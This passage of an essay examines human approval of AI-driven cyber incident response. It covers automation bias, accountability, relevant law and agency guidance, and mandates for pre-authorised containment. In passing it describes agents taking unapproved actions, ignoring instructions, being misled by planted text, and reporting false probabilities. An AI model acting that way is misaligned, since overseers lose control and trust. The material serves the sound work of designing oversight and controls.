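*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer that prompted them to respond to events but sometimes missed one. Students with the computer responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups had the same instruments. Many also followed the computer's advice when the instruments contradicted it. This tendency, called automation bias, could lead the wholesaler's handler to restore Saturday's backup without opening the Wednesday login record.

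An adviser that makes fewer mistakes can worsen the bias, because people find rare events harder to notice. In *Hacking the Human*, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) asked volunteers to sort emails and found that they caught a smaller share of the malicious ones when 1% were malicious than when 20% were. An analyst checking a good adviser is similarly looking for rare mistakes.

If an adviser is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches half of the mistakes, mistakes get through in 5% of cases. Suppose a better adviser is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only a fifth of its mistakes. Mistakes then get through in 0.8% of cases, so the organisation is much better off. But the reviewer now prevents mistakes in only 0.2% of cases, down from 5%, and the organisation may question whether her review is still worth paying for.

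Large numbers of requests also wear people down. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But doctors who are used to dismissing alerts may dismiss an important one too. Similarly, an analyst who has approved 150 sensible isolations since midnight may approve the next one out of habit, even if it disconnects the operating theatres.

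Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then expect people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't keep watching closely when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. If designers chose the machine because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators can't properly check those decisions and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator's help, may need the most investment in operator training.

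Evidence from medicine suggests that even experts can lose skill quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it a few months afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

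No comparable study of security analysts exists, but they could be more exposed than doctors. Junior analysts learn the job largely by sorting routine alerts, the work organisations most want to give to AI. If a company hands all of it over, in five years it may have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.

### The power to select the facts

Even an alert and skilled handler can decide only from what she sees. If the wholesaler's adviser had classified the Wednesday login as an employee working from a hotel and left it out of the timeline, the handler would have seen only one explanation, and restoring Saturday's backup would have been the obvious choice. The adviser would have determined the outcome even though she had time to think and nobody was pressing her.

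An AI adviser will always have some power over what the human sees, because 40,000 lines of records have to be condensed into a page that somebody can read. Human analysts have the same power when they brief a director, but the director can learn an analyst's habits and ask a second analyst. The same AI adviser may make the same omission every time, and an attacker who knows what it tends to ignore can hide there.

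The adviser also influences the decision through the options it lists. If it lists only "restore now" and "wait until Tuesday", it leaves out the older backup, which would be safer but require retyping orders. Whoever configures the adviser can therefore affect which losses the company accepts without changing its written risk appetite.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A person and an adviser may do worse together than one of them would alone if the person often defers to the adviser and sometimes overrules it when it's right. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

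The losses came mostly from tasks where people had to make a decision. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. With accuracy that low, people can't reliably tell when to overrule a more accurate AI. In experiments where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them didn't involve modern language models. Later trials with doctors have given mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, doctors used a system that compared their diagnosis with the AI's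 and explained where the two differed. With it, their accuracy rose from 75% to between 82% and 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. That was about as good as the AI alone, so the doctors didn't clearly improve on the AI's performance.

Trials like Microsoft's compare analysts who have an AI assistant with analysts who don't, so they can't show whether the AI would have done better alone. A buyer deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs results for the analyst alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

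All these studies scored answers against a known truth, such as whether a review was fake. Some questions in an incident also have a true answer, such as whether the program on the server is ransomware. If tests on the company's own alerts show that software answers such a question better than its analysts do, asking an analyst to confirm the answer may only add mistakes. But how many orders are worth retyping to avoid a 30% risk of three lost days depends on what the company wants, so the meta-analysis gives no reason to take that decision away from people. It does give a reason to stop giving the handler one "approve" button for both questions.

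### What makes an approval a real decision

An approval is a real decision if the approver could have refused for a good reason. That requires at least four things:

- **Time.** She can read the evidence and think about it before she has to answer.
- **Independent evidence.** She can check the important facts without relying on the adviser's summary.
- **The ability to refuse.** She has the authority to say no, another option to choose, and no reason to fear punishment for delay.
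- **Knowledge the machine lacks.** She knows or can find out something relevant, such as which hospital is running short of dressings.

The handler at the wholesaler has all four if she has an hour, can open the original records, may choose an older backup and can phone the administrator. The analyst who clicks through 200 prompts an hour has none of them, because she has no time to check anything, sees only the summary, answers to a manager who measures how fast she clears the queue, and has never heard of the machine she's about to disconnect. Her review costs the company money and may do little except give it someone to blame.

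Organisations can try to create these conditions, and some remedies have better evidence than others. The simplest way to give people more time is to ask them less often. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same drug interaction alerts. One sorted the alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result supports reserving human approval for the few decisions that need it and covering the rest with rules.

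Having the AI explain its advice is a weaker remedy for blind trust than its popularity suggests. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. An analyst who opens a link to the original login record gets independent evidence, which the AI's own explanation doesn't provide.

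Making people think before they see the advice has worked better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several methods of doing this on 199 people, including asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. The participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received advice with ordinary explanations. But they liked these methods least, and people who don't much enjoy thinking hard gained less from them. A SOC could use the method for a few major decisions a month, but analysts would probably find ways to avoid it if it applied to every alert.

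Stating uncertainty also seems to help, if the wording is right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. The phrase would presumably stop helping if it appeared in every answer.

An organisation can plant bad advice to test whether its analysts feel able to refuse it, just as it can plant test attacks to see how many they miss. Once a week, it might add a recommendation to isolate a healthy server to the queue, with a safeguard that stops the command from running, and count how often someone objects. If nobody objects for three months, the approvals are not protecting anything. The test mainly measures the problem rather than fixing it, although analysts who know that some of the advice is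 deliberately wrong may read the rest more carefully.

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator where that wasn't practical. Security teams could similarly investigate a sample of alerts without AI every week, and run an occasional exercise in which the AI adviser is unavailable or wrong. Nobody has yet shown how much practice analysts need to keep their skills. There is still a practical reason to hold such exercises, since in the middle of a real attack, Hugging Face's investigators lost the models they had planned to use.

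## Who is accountable, and how authority can be delegated in advance

Even an approver who barely reads the evidence gives an organisation someone to hold to account. No one can sue a program, dismiss it or call it before a regulator. Some people conclude that a person must take every containment decision.

### Causing, being at fault and answering

Suppose the hospital's software responds to a false alert at four in the morning by isolating the operating theatre server, and the hospital has to cancel six operations. The software caused the cancellations. A contractor is responsible, in the sense of being at fault, because he typed a threshold of 2% instead of 20%. The chief executive is answerable, even though she had never heard of the threshold. She has to explain the cancellations to the patients and put things right, and she may lose her job.

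If the contractor had typed the right number and the hospital had just been unlucky, nobody would have been at fault, but the hospital would still owe the patients an explanation. Someone should therefore always answer for a containment decision, but that person need not have made it. A hospital is generally liable if a nurse carelessly injures a patient at work, even if no director was on the ward. It hired her, trained her and chose how much to leave to her judgement.

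Unlike software, the nurse can explain what she did, and the risk of losing her licence gives her a reason to be careful. With software, the hospital has to ensure the same care by testing it, limiting what it can do and keeping a quick way to stop it.

Explanations can also be harder to get. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's national cyber agency wrote with five partner agencies, describes several AI agents that together make a wrong payment. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. A hospital in that position can apologise and pay compensation, but it can't say how it will prevent a repeat. That is a good reason to keep better logs and avoid software whose actions nobody can reconstruct, but having an analyst click "approve" wouldn't supply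 the missing explanation.

Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security firm Xcape, suggests in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* that liability should depend on control, causation, intent and duty of care. An organisation that gives an agent powerful credentials and little supervision would be liable for negligent deployment, and a developer would be liable for defects it should have foreseen. By that standard, an approver's share of the blame should depend on how much control she actually had.

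### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the approver may get much more than her share of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their control panel showed only that the plant had sent it the signal to close.

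In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a car drives itself.

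The analyst who clicks through 200 prompts an hour is in a similar position. If she approves the isolation of the operating theatres, investigators will find her name next to the action, but not the name of the manager who set her quota or the vendor whose summary left out the word "theatres". Requiring her approval then makes accountability worse, because the record identifies the person with the least control.

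The blame can also go the other way, if the manager who chose the software says the AI made the mistake. Either outcome is more likely if nobody decided beforehand who would be accountable for what.

### What the law requires

Five provisions of European and American law bear most directly on automated response:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive, Articles 20 and 23 | Larger organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport, and their managers | Managers approve and oversee security measures; the organisation gives early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
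| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | Avoid solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions |
| US SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Most companies that report to the US financial regulator | Decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and disclose it within four business days if so |
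| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them |

None of these requires a person to approve each containment action, though a contract or another law might.

Advance authorisation fits well with NIS2. A hospital's managers could approve automatic isolation as one of its security measures, and would then have to oversee how it worked. They can be personally liable if the hospital fails in its duty to manage cyber risk, so they would struggle to argue that the software was the IT department's responsibility rather than theirs.

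Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring a human decision, but only for decisions about individual people. Isolating a server isn't normally one of those, and locking a nurse's account for ten minutes probably doesn't affect her significantly enough to count. Software that suspended her from work on suspicion of theft might well break the rule, even if a person approved the suspension as a formality. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score.

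Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so a human on the loop can be enough. It requires human approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two people must then confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses, but the article has no such rule for containment.

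Much security software won't fall under Article 14. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding, and this one addresses only one of the grounds for classing software as high-risk. Software that also controls water pressure isn't solely for cybersecurity, and software that also evaluates employees' behaviour could be high-risk for that reason. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until at least December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

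The reporting rules also affect automation. The NIS2 and GDPR deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or breach, and the American deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material. If software contains an attack and closes the case without notifying anyone, the hospital could miss a deadline it didn't know it had. Software can draft the notices, but it has to alert a person to the incident promptly, even if nobody had to approve the containment.

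### What national cyber agencies advise

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including ASD's ACSC, issued the May 2026 guidance, which isn't binding and covers AI agents of every kind. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, classifying each action by its likely impact and how easily someone could reverse it. By that standard, software could probably isolate an ordinary laptop by itself but would need approval to isolate the theatre server.

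The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, where a delay does little harm, but it suits incident response badly. If ransomware is encrypting 3,000 files a minute, stopping to ask may be more dangerous than acting. A safer default for an incident-response agent might be to isolate the machine briefly and then ask.

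The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August, after several AI systems had taken actions that nobody had approved. According to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*, the agency wants organisations to settle who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it before the agent touches real systems. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. They should also be able to "pull the plug" at any moment, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. After an automated responder is stopped, the machines it has isolated stay isolated until somebody reconnects them.

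The NCSC also wants faster defence, and The Record describes its plan for a "Cyber Shield" that would work at the pace of AI-assisted attacks. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, proposes that defenders rate the risk of each action and automate the least risky first, which are often actions that advise a person. He admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that an action is low-risk. Before software can safely block a route into a network, for example, someone has to show that no customer depends on that route. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in late November the NCSC said agentic defence would in time be the best answer to AI-assisted attacks. Until it matures, the NCSC wants organisations to put basic security first.

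### Whether approval can scale to thousands of agents

Others think human approval is already becoming impractical. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will soon run thousands of agents. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel argues that human oversight alone fails. He imagines an agent that repairs a network at two in the morning after checking that the repair is within policy limits.

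Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each needs ten approvals a day. At two minutes each, the 10,000 approvals would take 333 hours, a day's work for about 42 people. If only one approval in a hundred needed a person, the reviews would take about 3.3 hours.

Both sides could accept the second arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, proposes approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and requiring human approval for changes with a broad or uncertain impact. The agencies ask for much the same arrangement.

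Sorting actions by impact remains difficult. An agent may mistake a server that runs the operating theatres for a test machine. Many small actions can also add up to a large one. Isolating one laptop has little impact, but an agent that isolates 800 laptops one at a time has closed the hospital's offices. The list of important systems should therefore come from a record that the agent can't edit, and any limit should apply to the agent's actions in total.

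### What a mandate contains

To approve a class of actions in advance, an organisation needs a mandate that states what the software may do and what happens afterwards. In *The future of automated incident response* (2022), Andrew Cormack, then a regulatory adviser at Jisc, a technology body for British universities, drew up useful questions for this. He pictured a security robot between the systems it controls and its human partner.

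On the robot's side, he asked which levers it can pull and how each could go wrong. A spam filter that can delete messages could delete all of them. He also asked what data the robot can see and whether an enemy could mislead it. On the human side, he listed three needs:

- **Controls.** The partner may have to approve an action first, correct it soon afterwards, take over, or switch the robot to a simpler method when it nears the limits of its ability.
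- **Signals.** She has to know when to use those controls, for example from a warning that the situation is unusual.
- **Logs.** She needs records to work out later what happened.

The two mandates below are invented. Their thresholds follow from the costs of isolation and attack already given for the hospital and the shop.

| | Hospital: theatre schedule server | Shop: loyalty card server |
|---|---|---|
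| **Permitted actions** | Isolate the server | Isolate the server |
| **Confidence threshold** | 5% for a brief isolation; 20% to continue it if nobody answers | 4% if the owner is reachable; 0.4% if not |
| **Protected systems** | Drug ordering and patient monitors, which need a person's approval | Tills and card readers, which need the owner's approval |
| **Time limit** | Ten minutes per isolation, unless a person or the 20% rule extends it; mandate lapses after six months | Isolation lasts until someone has checked the server; mandate lapses after a year |
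| **Reversal** | Any technician on duty can reconnect it, using an account that the software can't disable | The security provider reconnects it when the owner phones |
| **Logging** | The alert, the estimated probability, the action and the time, in a record that the software can't alter | The same, with a copy emailed to the owner |
| **Escalation** | Phone the handler at once and the duty manager after five minutes; ask first after two isolations in a night | Text the owner at once; ask first after three isolations in a week |
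| **Review** | Within a day of each isolation, and before the server takes on a new job | Every month, and before the shop changes its tills |

The shop's mandate is looser because a mistaken isolation does it little harm. The hospital accepts a short interruption on weak evidence but wants a person involved before operations start being cancelled. A rule like the one in the hospital's last row would have helped the medical wholesaler, whose old playbook became dangerous when someone moved the order system onto the file server. A new mandate also needs closer checking at first. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions.

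Writing the mandate into an agent's instructions isn't enough, because the agent might ignore them or be misled by text that an attacker has planted. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a safer design for searching security records. The AI plans a search, and separate software checks it against approved templates and limits on time and size. A person approves sensitive searches, and the system logs everything. The paper claims only that the design is plausible, not that it has worked in production.

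The same design could control server isolation. The agent would request it, and a separate program holding the necessary password would check the mandate before acting. An attacker who fooled the agent could make it request that drug ordering be disconnected, but the program would reject the request. The agent could still report a false probability for the theatre server, so the program should take that figure from a separate detector where possible.

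### Whether a mandate only moves the decision

A mandate moves the human decision earlier rather than removing it, and for containment this is mostly an advantage. Before an incident, the hospital's directors can ask surgeons what would happen if the schedule were unavailable for ten minutes, test the rule on last year's alerts and hear from patients. A handler woken at four in the morning can do none of this. Because the directors approved the rule in advance, they also can't claim afterwards that they didn't know about it.

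People who authorise a response in advance can't know what will be happening on the night, such as a motorway crash nearby. Setting conditions and having the software escalate to a person can make up for some of this, but only in circumstances that somebody foresaw or that the software can recognise as unusual. Deciding in advance is therefore a mistake if the missing facts matter more than the delay of asking someone. They often will when the decision is whether to pay a ransom, because the facts emerge over days and there is time to discuss them, but much less often when it is whether to isolate a system for ten minutes.

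Hospitals also delegate authority in advance. A written protocol may allow a nurse to give certain drugs without calling a doctor first. The nurse can see that a patient doesn't fit the protocol and stop, but software may not detect that an incident falls outside its rules, so its authority should usually be narrower than the nurse's.

Moving the decision from an analyst to a director can also move the blame to her without giving her real control, if she has five minutes to sign a mandate that a vendor wrote. To make a real decision, she needs the same conditions as an analyst, including test results from someone other than the vendor.

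If the board authorises a vague mandate, such as "any proportionate action to protect the hospital", it leaves the software to choose between delayed operations and stolen records during the attack. The board can check for this by giving the draft to two people separately, along with five invented cases, and asking what the software may do in each. If their answers differ, the draft still leaves that choice open.
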